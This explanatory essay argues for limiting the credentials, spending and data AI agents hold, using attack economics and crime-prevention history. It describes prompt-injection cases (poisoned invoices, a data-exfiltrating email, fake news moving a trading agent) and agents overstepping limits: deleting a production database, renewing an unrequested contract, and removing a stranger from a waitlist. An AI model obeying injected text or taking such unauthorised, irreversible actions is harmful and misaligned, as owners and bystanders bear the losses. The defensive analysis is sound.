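# Lowering the value of what AI agents hold instead of guarding access to it

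## What does it mean to lower the value of what an agent holds?

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as email, files or payments, to act for a person or organisation, its owner. An agent can send a message or move money itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes agents as language models combined with "tools, credentials, and an objective". Agents are worth attacking largely because of their credentials. If an attacker tricks or robs an agent, its owner bears the loss.

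An agent's owner can lower the value of what the agent holds, so that a successful attack gains the attacker little. The owner can also guard access, which means making a successful attack less likely, for example with filters, logins and models trained to resist manipulation.

### What an office assistant holds

An AI assistant at a small wholesale firm might read the accounts mailbox, pay suppliers' invoices and use the customer file to answer questions about bills. To do this work, it needs a good deal of access to the firm's data and money.

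The valuable things an agent holds include credentials, which are secrets or signed statements that a service accepts as proof of permission. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists the kinds that agents have to manage: keys and access tokens, which software presents to a service in place of a password, session tokens, and one-time passwords that arrive by email. The emailed passwords are easy to overlook. An assistant that can read the accounts mailbox can read every login code sent there, so it holds credentials that nobody decided to give it.

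The assistant also has authority to spend through the firm's bank or payment service. It has data in the customer file and years of correspondence. It has computing power, since it runs on a machine and draws on a paid model account. Thieves wanted computing power long before there were agents. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) noted underground markets for processor time on hijacked home computers. Finally, the assistant has its owner's name and standing. Suppliers treat its emails as the firm's, and a contract it accepts may bind the firm.

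Many of the credentials are bearer tokens. Under the internet standard set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who possesses such a token can use it, as with cash. Unlike cash, a token can carry restrictions. It can expire (the sample token in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds), and it has a scope, the list of actions and resources it permits. A service refuses any request outside that scope.

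Scopes are often far wider than the job requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in a single repository. Parkinson and colleagues therefore measure an agent by its effective authority, meaning every operation it can bring about, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach, whether or not its owner intended it.

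### Two routes to compromise

A compromise happens when an attacker steers the agent or steals what it holds. A defence against one of these attacks may give no protection against the other.

Attackers usually steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in what the agent reads that gets it to follow their instructions. The wholesale firm's assistant might open an invoice with a line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the whole balance is due today. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Nothing inside it firmly marks the invoice as something to read and the owner's request as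 something to obey. The essay calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party causes to misuse its powers.

Real injections can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email is written as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It lists plausible chores, then mentions that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails on new employees, the attack worked in half of the tests.

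An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use them without having to manipulate the model. In August 2025 a group that Google tracks as UNC6395 used access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales, to copy data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records. The thefts ran from at least 8 to 18 August, and Google knew of more than 700 organisations that they might have affected, according to CyberScoop. On 20 August Drift's maker, Salesloft, urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but its notice did not mention that any had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025).

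In an injection the agent misuses a valid credential, while in a theft somebody else uses it. If the wholesale firm moves its bank key into a vault that the assistant cannot read, a thief can no longer copy the key from the assistant's files. But an injected assistant can still ask the vault's software to make a payment, and the payment will look routine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in four allied countries, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker acts through the trusted agent.

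The consequence of a compromise is what actually happens in the world afterward, and it can be small even when the compromise succeeds. If the assistant believes the fraudulent invoice and attempts a payment that the bank refuses, the firm has suffered a compromise with almost no consequence. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with controls in place. David C puts the worst case for an injection at whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For a theft, the limit is what the stolen credential permits. The owner sets both limits in advance by deciding which tools and credentials to give the agent.

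### Smaller chances and smaller losses

Economists have an older vocabulary for the choice. Ehrlich and Becker, writing about insurance, distinguished self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which reduces its size. Grossklags and colleagues carried the distinction into computer security, with a firewall as their example of protection and a backup as their example of insurance. For a single owner, leaving out what the defences cost, their model comes down to

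expected loss = *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *s*)

where *p* is the probability of an attack, *L* is the loss if it succeeds against an owner with no defences, *e* is the share of attacks that protection stops, and *s* is the share of the loss that self-insurance removes. Guarding access raises *e*. Lowering the value of what the agent holds raises *s*.

Suppose the wholesale firm has a 10% chance of being attacked in a year and would lose $200,000 if the attack succeeded. Without protection, its expected loss is $20,000. A guard that stops nine in ten attacks cuts this to $2,000, and so do limits that remove nine-tenths of the loss. But with only the guard, the firm loses the full $200,000 in about one year in a hundred, which might close it, while with only the limits it loses $20,000 in about one year in ten. Using both cuts the expected loss to $200.

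Limits are attractive because they do not depend on the model's judgement. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), on coding agents, argues that better detection can reduce but not eliminate the risk of manipulation, so explicit constraints should fix an agent's authority regardless of what the model believes. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however sophisticated its reasoning, so the protection should last as agents grow more capable. This is right about credentials that nobody issues, but it does not cover those the task needs. How well guarding access can protect those is a separate dispute.

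Employers have long managed people this way. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer trains them to spot false claims, expects some to get through anyway, and uses software to cap what any one customer can receive.

### Four limits on the invoice assistant

The wholesale firm can limit what its assistant holds by time, scope, amount or content.

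The simplest way to lower a credential's value is to limit how long it works. If the firm pays its invoices on Tuesday and Friday mornings, it can replace the assistant's permanent bank credential with one that expires when the morning's payments are done. A thief who finds Tuesday's credential in a log file on Wednesday can't use it. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less because a short lifetime reduces the impact of a leak.

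A limit on scope restricts what the credential can do while it is valid. The assistant might be allowed to read the mailbox but not delete from it, and to pay suppliers on an approved list but not add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details. The fraudulent invoice then fails even if the assistant accepts it as genuine. Under the Australian government guidance, organisations should confine an agent's entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed.

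Access to money should also be limited by amount. The firm could have its payment service refuse any single payment above $2,000 and any total above $10,000 a week. The payment service has to enforce these limits because an attacker who can persuade the model to make a payment can presumably also persuade it to ignore a rule in its instructions. OpenAI's enterprise guide advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Computing power can be limited too, by capping running time or the number of calls to the model.

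Content matters most for the customer file. To answer a question about one bill, the assistant needs that customer's balance and recent invoices, not everybody's addresses and payment history. Restricting what the assistant can send is a poor substitute. The OpenAI guide says of an agent that summarises customer cases that approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive data, and that the data may still leave by another permitted path.

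One of these limits cannot replace another. The same guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the price may be under the ceiling, but the renewal is a new contract with legal effect, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts. A spending limit would not prevent this, so the owner also needs to restrict the agent to its task and require separate approval for new commitments. The renewal would also use the owner's name, which is the hardest of the five holdings to ration. A firm can issue a payment credential for one morning and $2,000, but it has no obvious way to give an agent only a small part of its reputation.

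Limits also delay legitimate work. A genuine invoice for $2,400 now has to wait for a person to approve it. OpenAI's guide warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push staff towards less governed tools. If that happens, the owner has a second agent with no limits.

### Deterrence and containment

Arguments for lowering the value of what an agent holds tend to conflate deterrence, the claim that attackers will stop trying, with containment, the claim that successful attacks will do little damage. Either claim can be true without the other.

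*Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, a study of military strategy, defines deterrence as persuading an adversary that he is better off not acting. In the study, he holds back because he expects to fail or to suffer too much in succeeding. Lowering the value of what an agent holds adds another reason, which is that success would bring him too little. It reduces the attacker's gain, meaning what he can obtain from a compromise minus the cost of turning it into money or some other goal. Containment reduces the owner's loss, which can be very different from the attacker's gain. A thief might get very little for the wholesale firm's customer list, while the firm loses its largest client over the leak. Good backups reduce the firm's loss from a wiped database but don't change the resale price of a stolen copy.

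The formula from Grossklags and colleagues covers only containment, because it treats *p*, the chance of an attack, as given. Deterrence means that *p* falls as the attacker's gain falls, which depends on whether the attack is still profitable and on what attackers know. Someone who sends the same poisoned invoice to ten thousand firms cannot see which of them cap their payments, so one firm's cap will contain its loss without deterring anyone. Deterrence probably needs limits that are common enough, or visible enough, for attackers to expect them.

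Containment also limits damage when there is no attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a maker of rental management software, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misread routine task and records a 30-hour outage. The agent had used a token that the company created only to add and remove web domains. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS did not know that the token gave full access to everything it kept with its hosting provider, including the power to delete stored data, and its last available backup was three months old. If the token had worked only for managing domains, the agent's deletion request would have failed.

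*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that giving an agent the least privilege its task allows limits the impact of agents that misbehave as well as those that attackers compromise. The damage can also fall on people other than the agent's owner. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. If the booking system had confined the assistant to its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place on the list.

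## When does an attack on an agent stop paying?

Attackers who want money give up on an attack when it costs more than it brings in. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model in which the value of an attack is the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. An owner who lowers the value of what an agent holds reduces the profit from each victim. The model leaves out spies, saboteurs and others who want something besides money. It also leaves out the owner's loss, since the attacker does not bear it.

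### The break-even point

Some attempts on an agent fail, and an attacker can rarely turn everything within reach into cash. With a term for each of these, the model becomes

attacker's profit = *N* × *r* × *k* × *V* − *C*

where *N* is the number of agents the attacker targets, *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, *V* is the value within reach at each compromised agent, *k* is the share of that value the attacker can cash out, and *C* is the cost of the campaign. The attacker breaks even when *V* equals *C* / (*N* × *r* × *k*).

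Suppose an attacker sends a poisoned invoice to 10,000 agents, succeeds with 1% of them and can cash out 30% of what each holds. If the campaign costs $2,500, the attacker needs $25 from each of the 100 compromised agents to break even, so each must hold about $83. If every owner caps the agent's spending at $50, the attacker collects $1,500 and loses $1,000. But if AI cuts the cost of the campaign to $300, the break-even holding falls to $10, and the same $50 cap leaves the attacker a profit of $1,200.

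These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the other terms. The table gives the break-even value per agent for the same 100 compromises.

| Share the attacker can cash out | Campaign costs $2,500 | Campaign costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $833 | $100 |
| 30% | $83 | $10 |
| 100% | $25 | $3 |

A $50 cap deters even the cheap campaign if the attacker can cash out only 3%, but it doesn't deter even the expensive one if the attacker can cash out everything.

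The wholesale firm from the previous section capped its assistant's payments at $2,000 each, which is above every figure in the table. The cap limits the firm's loss but would not make this attack unprofitable. The firm can't lower the cap much, because its suppliers send real invoices of that size. A list of approved suppliers would do more to deter a thief, because it reduces the share the thief can cash out.

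Guarding access lowers the success rate *r*, and in this formula halving *r* doubles the break-even value. That may not hold for every kind of attacker. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models rival sellers who plant text in web pages so that AI search engines will favour their products. When both succeed, the search results get worse and the market shrinks for both. Cutting a high success rate to a moderate one can then make attacks more attractive, because each seller still gains from manipulation but is less likely to shrink the market. Thieves who rob agents do not usually compete this way, so the simpler formula probably suits them better.

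### Why stolen bank passwords are cheap

The best evidence on the cash-out share comes from older research on bank fraud. Florêncio and Herley begin *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* by noting that American consumers rarely pay when thieves empty their accounts. A US rule, Regulation E, limits a consumer's liability for a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund the whole loss.

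Florêncio and Herley infer from this that a password alone cannot be enough to move money out of an account irreversibly. If it were, any customer could send money to an account they secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not survive this, so they must be able to reverse any transfer that a customer can start with a password and later deny. For irreversible payments, such as Western Union transfers, the bank or the payment company wants the sender to appear in person, show identification and sign.

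Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have found a work-from-home job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim reports the fraud, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the thief has in effect stolen $8,100 from the mule.

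Mules are much harder to find than passwords. Researchers studying Torpig, a network of hijacked computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days. To use them all at that rate, the thieves behind this network alone would need about 300,000 mules a year, since most mules handle only one transfer. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. *Phishing and Money Mules* also identifies recruiting mules as the bottleneck in online fraud.

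This would explain why stolen passwords are so cheap. Sellers on underground markets have asked $500 for credentials to accounts holding a total of $10 million. Florêncio and Herley argue that nobody would sell the password to a $5,000 account for $5 if emptying the account were easy. They set a loose upper limit on asking prices at 5% of the balance. In the $2,500 campaign above, an attacker who could only sell credentials at that price would need each compromised agent to hold $500.

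The evidence for this is indirect. Florêncio and Herley reason from banking rules and advertised prices, and they know of no published account in which anyone observed a completed sale. They limit their argument to American consumers. Businesses have less protection, although banks often recover stolen business funds too. In five thefts from American organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs documented, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken. The thieves may have kept more than the remaining $1 million, because some of the recovered money could have been the mules' own.

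An agent that pays through a bank account benefits from the same obstacles, but it's less clear that its owner would get a refund. Wells Fargo's guarantee, for example, covers money removed by someone the customer has not authorised. An owner whose agent falls for a fraudulent invoice did authorise the agent, so a bank might refuse the claim.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

An agent can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, records who holds them. Anyone with a wallet's private key can send its tokens, and no bank can reverse a transfer once the network has confirmed it.

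This removes the main reason for using a mule, which is to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. Bitcoin is a precedent. Carlini and colleagues cite it as a recent technology that changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit transfers easier. If a thief can cash out everything in a stablecoin wallet, the break-even value in the $2,500 campaign falls from $83 to $25. A $50 wallet is worth as much to the thief as a bank account holding $167 at the 30% rate, or one holding $1,000 whose password sells for 5% of the balance.

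The real share is probably below 100%, because a thief wants money that can't be traced as well as money that can't be taken back, and most blockchains are public. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at a given address, and many exchanges check a customer's identity before paying out ordinary money. But these obstacles work only if somebody notices the theft and acts before the thief swaps the tokens for something else, which may take an automated thief only minutes.

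Irreversible payments also make the owner's position worse. Florêncio and Herley argue that a bank can promise refunds because it can reverse transfers that customers later deny. If a wallet provider made the same promise for stablecoin payments, customers could send money to another account of their own, deny making the payment, and claim a refund. Owners should therefore expect to bear the losses from fraudulent stablecoin payments, and they have reason to set a much lower limit on these payments than on bank transfers. A provider could restore some protection by holding each payment for a few hours, but that wouldn't work for an agent that needs to buy something immediately.

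### Large orders that earn the attacker little

An attacker who makes an agent move a lot of money sometimes keeps almost none of it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this with an agent that trades shares, adding invented news to the market information it read. The invented items gave the agent false evidence but contained no instructions, so they were not prompt injections. The agent followed its owner's instructions to trade on the news.

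The test agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and made decisions about 15 American stocks. Invented news changed its decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for text that tried to override its instructions. Two posts of about 30 words, one reporting a chief executive's arrest and the other a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on every stock every time. When Wang and Saxena presented the invented news as an ordinary headline, it changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46% to 72% of trials.

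A simulation replayed two months of real prices for six stocks to estimate what the attack was worth. The agent had $10,000 of its owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. Each favourable invented story led it to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. An attacker could write such a story with a language model for less than a cent.

The agent spends that $16,000 on shares that belong to its owner, so the attacker receives none of it. To make money, the attacker would have to buy the same shares first and sell them after the agent's order raises the price. Wang and Saxena estimate the gain at about $10 per agent, or roughly 0.06% of the order. They base this on a rough calculation of how far such an order moves a price, not on a measurement, and they assume that the attacker has capital and a brokerage account.

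The owner's result bore no relation to the attacker's $10, so an owner who judged the danger by what attackers could earn would miss nearly all of the effects. Repeated false good news left the owner $1,309 better off on average than if the agent had not read it, mostly because one of the six stocks rose sharply, but it also exposed the owner to larger falls in value along the way. Repeated false bad news left the owner $309 worse off on average, because the agent sold or stayed out of shares that went on to rise.

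A gain of $10 per agent may still be enough to attract an attacker, because one post reaches every agent that reads the same feed and each additional victim costs nothing. If 10,000 agents reacted, the attacker would gain about $100,000 by this estimate, and perhaps more if the agents' orders arrived within a few seconds of one another. Wang and Saxena do not say how many agents would make the attack worthwhile. Capping the size of each order would reduce both the owner's exposure and the attacker's gain, but posting is so cheap that a cap alone is unlikely to deter anyone who already has the capital to carry out the attack.

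### Weak targets and small thefts

Most people neglect basic precautions online, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley explain this by the difference between attacking one person and attacking millions. Somebody who knows the name of your dog might be able to get into your bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A mass attack has to make money on average across everyone it targets, and many attacks that would work on a particular person would lose money at that scale.

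Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that attackers need either costs that stay low as the number of victims grows or an efficient way to find the people worth attacking. His *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* looks at criminals who attack one victim at a time. They reach far fewer people than mass attackers, so they have to pick richer ones, which requires wealth to be both concentrated among a few people and visible from outside.

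An agent with a visibly low cap is therefore a poor choice for an attacker who selects victims. But in a mass attack, *V* is an average over every agent in the campaign, so a few rich targets can make the whole campaign profitable. In the $2,500 campaign, if 3.5% of the agents hold $1,000 and the rest hold $50, the average reaches $83 and the attacker breaks even. The $50 limit would have to cover more than 96% of the agents to deter this attacker.

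Small thefts can also add up. In Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said of mass attacks, "The rewards are growing linearly and the costs are growing sub-linearly." Whether a low cap can defeat such an attack depends on what the attacker spends on each additional target. Suppose the campaign's $300 all goes to preparation, and sending the invoice to more agents is free. With a million targets instead of 10,000, the break-even value falls from $10 to 10 cents, and no useful agent could have a cap that low. If the attacker instead spends the $300 at 3 cents for each of 10,000 agents, the break-even value stays at $10 however many agents are added. Anything that forces an attacker to spend a little on each target, such as differences in how owners set up their agents, keeps the break-even value from falling below some minimum.

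Taking small sums repeatedly from the same owner is harder. Florêncio and Herley considered a thief who tries to take $10,000 from one account in a thousand transfers of $10. To have an even chance of finishing, the thief must face a chance of detection below 0.07% on each transfer. They concluded that a thief would do better to attempt large transfers. But their argument depends on somebody looking at the account, and an owner who has an agent pay the bills may also have it check them. Even a weekly cap of $50 allows a patient thief to take $2,600 in a year. A thief who takes $10 once from each of a thousand owners is harder still for any one of them to notice. The payment service is more likely to notice, since it can see a thousand small payments going to the same place.

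### What AI does to the cost of an attack

AI makes several of these calculations less reassuring. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a language model could search social media for personal details that help guess a victim's passwords and answers to security questions. Finding a detail such as a dog's name used to take too much work to be worthwhile. They argue that attackers have so far had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and tailoring attacks to a few valuable ones. A model could let them tailor attacks to many victims.

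The researchers also paid $270 to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It found three serious flaws, or one for every $90. Companies with millions of users pay an average of about $501 for a report of a similar flaw. Because the extensions had so few users, the researchers judged that attacks on them were unlikely to be profitable yet.

In another test, the same model transferred $500 on a bank's website, using 11 clicks, 7 text entries and about $3 of computing. At a 30% cash-out share, spending $3 pays off on any account that holds more than $10. The researchers had to copy the model's commands to the browser by hand, and the bank asks for a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient, so a real theft would have taken more work. But they expected prices to keep falling. They reported that GPT-4o-mini was already more than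 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 at launch, and better at finding passwords in emails. A model can also raise the profit from each victim, for instance by searching a stolen mailbox for blackmail material.

Their view of what models can do is now out of date. In 2025 they wrote that language models were less capable than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and so were unlikely to give much help to the most sophisticated attackers. When they tested models on browser extensions, the models found flaws but could not build working attacks from them. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the country's AI Security Institute, and that nobody had planted a flaw in it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the centre as calling this "a significant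 step up in cyber capability". The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

This test result strengthens the economic argument in the 2025 paper. The paper warned about cheap attacks on obscure software and ordinary people because it assumed that models of the time could not breach well-defended systems. That assumption no longer holds. However, the test result does not show how much such an attack costs, and the break-even value depends on that cost.

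Recent attacks provide evidence about cost. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking software, originally written to test an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These systems work faster and search more thoroughly than people without such tools, and they cost little to run at scale. They have not been exploiting new kinds of weakness, but the NCSC says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". It also says the attacks are noisy and easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter.

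Martin's account gives no price per attack, so it can't be used to calculate a new break-even value. It does support the $300 campaign's assumption that AI is making large-scale attacks cheaper. Owners will find it hard to lower their spending caps in proportion. If the cost of an attack falls by 90%, a cap must also fall by 90% to deter the same attacker, and an agent that can spend only $5 may be of no use to its owner.

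The cash-out share depends more on how payments work than on the price of computing. A cheaper model does not by itself make a bank transfer irreversible or supply a mule with a bank account. It may still make mules easier to recruit, since recruiters rely largely on persuasive messages. Carlini and colleagues cite studies suggesting that language models may already match human experts at writing fraudulent emails.

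## Has lowering the reward reduced crime before?

If the break-even argument is right, thieves will give up when there is too little to take. Bus companies, phone makers and banks have tried lowering the reward, mostly against thieves who had no AI to help them.

Criminologists call the general approach situational crime prevention. In *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), Clarke defines it as changing the settings of specific crimes to make those crimes harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. It doesn't try to reform the criminal. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's later table, *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, also lists reducing the rewards alongside increasing the effort and the risks.

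Two of Clarke's techniques resemble what an agent's owner can do. The first is to remove the target. During the California Gold Rush, a mine that kept losing silver to stagecoach robbers began casting it in 400-pound cubes, which nobody could carry off on horseback. An agent's owner removes a target by keeping customers' addresses away from the agent. The second technique is to deny the thief the benefit of what he takes. Shops do this with tags that spill ink on a garment when a shoplifter tampers with them, and an agent's owner can do it by issuing a credential that expires in an hour.

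Clarke's examples often combine several measures. On one British housing estate, burglaries fell from 526 a year to 132 three years later, after a programme that included removing coin-operated gas and electricity meters. But the programme also improved security at recently burgled houses, so removing the meters may account for only part of the drop. The effect of lowering the reward is easier to isolate in the case of buses.

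### Exact fares on buses

In 1968 bus drivers in Washington, D.C., carried as much as $175 to make change. Robbers held up 233 buses in just over the first four months of that year, compared with 327 in all of 1967. On 17 May a robber shot and killed a driver, John Earl Talley, and police said the robbers got no cash.

The drivers' union told its members not to carry change at night. The bus company offered to reduce the amount drivers carried to $10, much as an owner might lower an AI agent's spending limit. The union's international president, John Elliott, replied that a driver shot over $10 "is no less dead than one who has been robbed of $175". He saw no correlation between the amount of money and the risk of attack.

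The city's transit regulator decided that bus drivers should carry no cash. *The Scrip System of the D.C. Transit System* (1970), by the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Commission, describes how a passenger without the exact fare received a paper voucher, called scrip, to redeem at one of the bus company's offices. The driver sealed the passenger's money in an envelope and put it into a locked box that he could not open. The system ran at night from 11 June and all day from 4 August, with signs on the buses saying that drivers carried no money.

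The commission counted four robberies connected with the transit system between June and October, two of them thefts of scrip. In the largest, robbers took $1,400 in cash from two employees who had collected it from a liquor store that sold bus tokens. Some of the money once carried on buses was now kept in shops. Public libraries stopped selling tokens partly because staff feared the libraries now held enough money to attract robbers.

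Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, studied the same change in New York, which introduced exact fares in August 1969. Bus robberies had risen from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the change, and afterwards they never exceeded seven a month. They also cite a Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities, where monthly bus robberies fell by 98% on average.

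The Stanford study compared at most six months before the change with at most nine months after it, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasted. Cities also tended to act after a surge in robberies, part of which might have subsided anyway. Still, a 98% fall across 15 cities is unlikely to be due to chance. According to *Crime on the Bus*, 34 cities had exact fares and locked fareboxes by the end of August 1969.

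New York had already tried raising the risk of arrest. In 1965 it increased its transit police from 1,219 to more than 3,100 and put an officer on nearly every train and in every station at night. Night-time felonies fell by about two-thirds, at a cost of about $35,000 for each felony prevented. Washington's scrip trial had a federal grant of $86,700, and the bus company needed 30 depot clerks instead of 46. Passengers had to find the right change, and they lost money because they redeemed only about 40% of their scrip.

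### Where the bus robbers went

Criminals who find one target less rewarding may move to another, which criminologists call displacement. In New York, many seemed to have moved to the subway. Subway robberies had been growing by 46% a year before exact fares, and grew by 92% a year afterward. Police officers who had questioned arrested robbers were sure the men had switched from other targets.

Chaiken and colleagues found it more convincing that some subway robbers had switched to buses in 1968 and gone back when the cash on buses disappeared. Subway robberies had followed a trend of about 56% growth a year since 1965. They dipped below that trend only while bus robberies were common, and returned to it in 1970. But the combined total for buses and subways was above the trend during the dip, so the buses had attracted additional robberies, and these did not reappear in the subway.

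The robberies may have reappeared elsewhere. Taxi robberies rose in the three months after exact fares began, though Chaiken and colleagues considered the evidence that robbers had moved to taxis "marginal at best". They thought it reasonable to believe that at least some of the robbers had found targets that nobody was checking.

Clarke cites a 1994 review of 55 studies of displacement. The reviewer found no displacement in 22 and only partial displacement in the other 33. These counts may be too favourable, because displaced crime is easy to miss when it spreads thinly over many places and kinds of offence. Clarke argues that a replacement crime has to suit the criminal. When West Germany began enforcing a helmet law, anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse without a helmet became conspicuous, and annual motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986. Car thefts rose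 by only a few thousand, and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980.

### A lock for stolen phones

People need to carry their phones, so phone makers tried to make a stolen phone useless to anyone else. Apple added Activation Lock to its iPhone software in September 2013. Once an owner disables a stolen phone remotely, reactivating it requires the owner's Apple ID and password. Owners had to turn the feature on themselves until Apple made it standard with the iPhone 6.

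In February 2015, officials in New York, San Francisco and London announced large falls in phone crime. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) reports that iPhone robberies fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, while robberies of all mobile phones fell by 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco. These figures cover January 2013 to December 2014, according to SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of "kill switch"*. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports that in London, thefts of smartphones from the person fell by 40% and robberies by 38% between the years before and after October 2013.

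The officials who published these numbers had campaigned for the lock. New York's attorney general, San Francisco's district attorney and London's mayor together led the Secure Our Smartphones initiative. The Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International "Secure Our Smartphones" Initiative* (2013) dates his involvement to August 2013, a month before Apple released the lock. Their figures also lack a control group, so a general decline in street robbery or a change in policing could have produced part of the fall.

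Samsung phones are a rough comparison, because Samsung began adding a similar lock only in April 2014, and only to some models. In the first five months of 2014, New York thefts of Apple devices fell by 17% while thefts of Samsung products rose by 51%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Kill switch' tech cut iPhone thefts by 40 percent in San Francisco*. A general decline in robbery should have reduced both, so the lock probably had some effect, and some thieves may have switched brands.

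The two percentages do not show how many thieves switched from Apple to Samsung, because thieves had been stealing far more Apple phones. If they had stolen 1,000 Apple phones and 100 Samsungs, the same changes would mean 170 fewer Apple thefts and only 51 more Samsung thefts. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) made this point about San Francisco, where Apple remained by far the most stolen brand, in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*. Part of the Samsung increase could also have come from more people carrying Samsung phones.

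Results also differed between cities. In *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Is No Cure for Crime*, Priezkalns summarises a Wall Street Journal review that found less smartphone crime in Austin, Oakland and San Francisco in the six months after the lock appeared. In Seattle, iPhone thefts rose by 32%.

### How London's thieves got around the lock

London's improvement did not last. The officials said in 2015 that monthly phone thefts had halved, sparing 20,000 victims a year, which implies that about 20,000 thefts a year remained. In 2024 the police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The two counts may cover different offences, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

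It is also unclear when the increase began and what started it. But locked phones still have buyers, as police have found by uncovering the trade in stolen phones. London's current mayor, Sadiq Khan, says this trade is worth £50 million a year. Some middlemen unlock stolen phones, and others break them up for parts, since a disabled phone still has a working screen. Gangs smuggle phones out of the country.

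In *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, Farrell (2015) warned that phone locks might run into the same problems as blacklisting, an older measure. Every handset has a 15-digit serial number, which networks can use to refuse service to phones reported stolen. This would make stolen phones worthless if every network took part. But an industry count in 2012 found only eight countries in which every network shared its list internationally each day, and the main destinations for smuggled phones had little or no blacklisting. Thieves could also give a phone a new serial number, and one study estimated that at least 5% of the phones in use in Britain had been given one.

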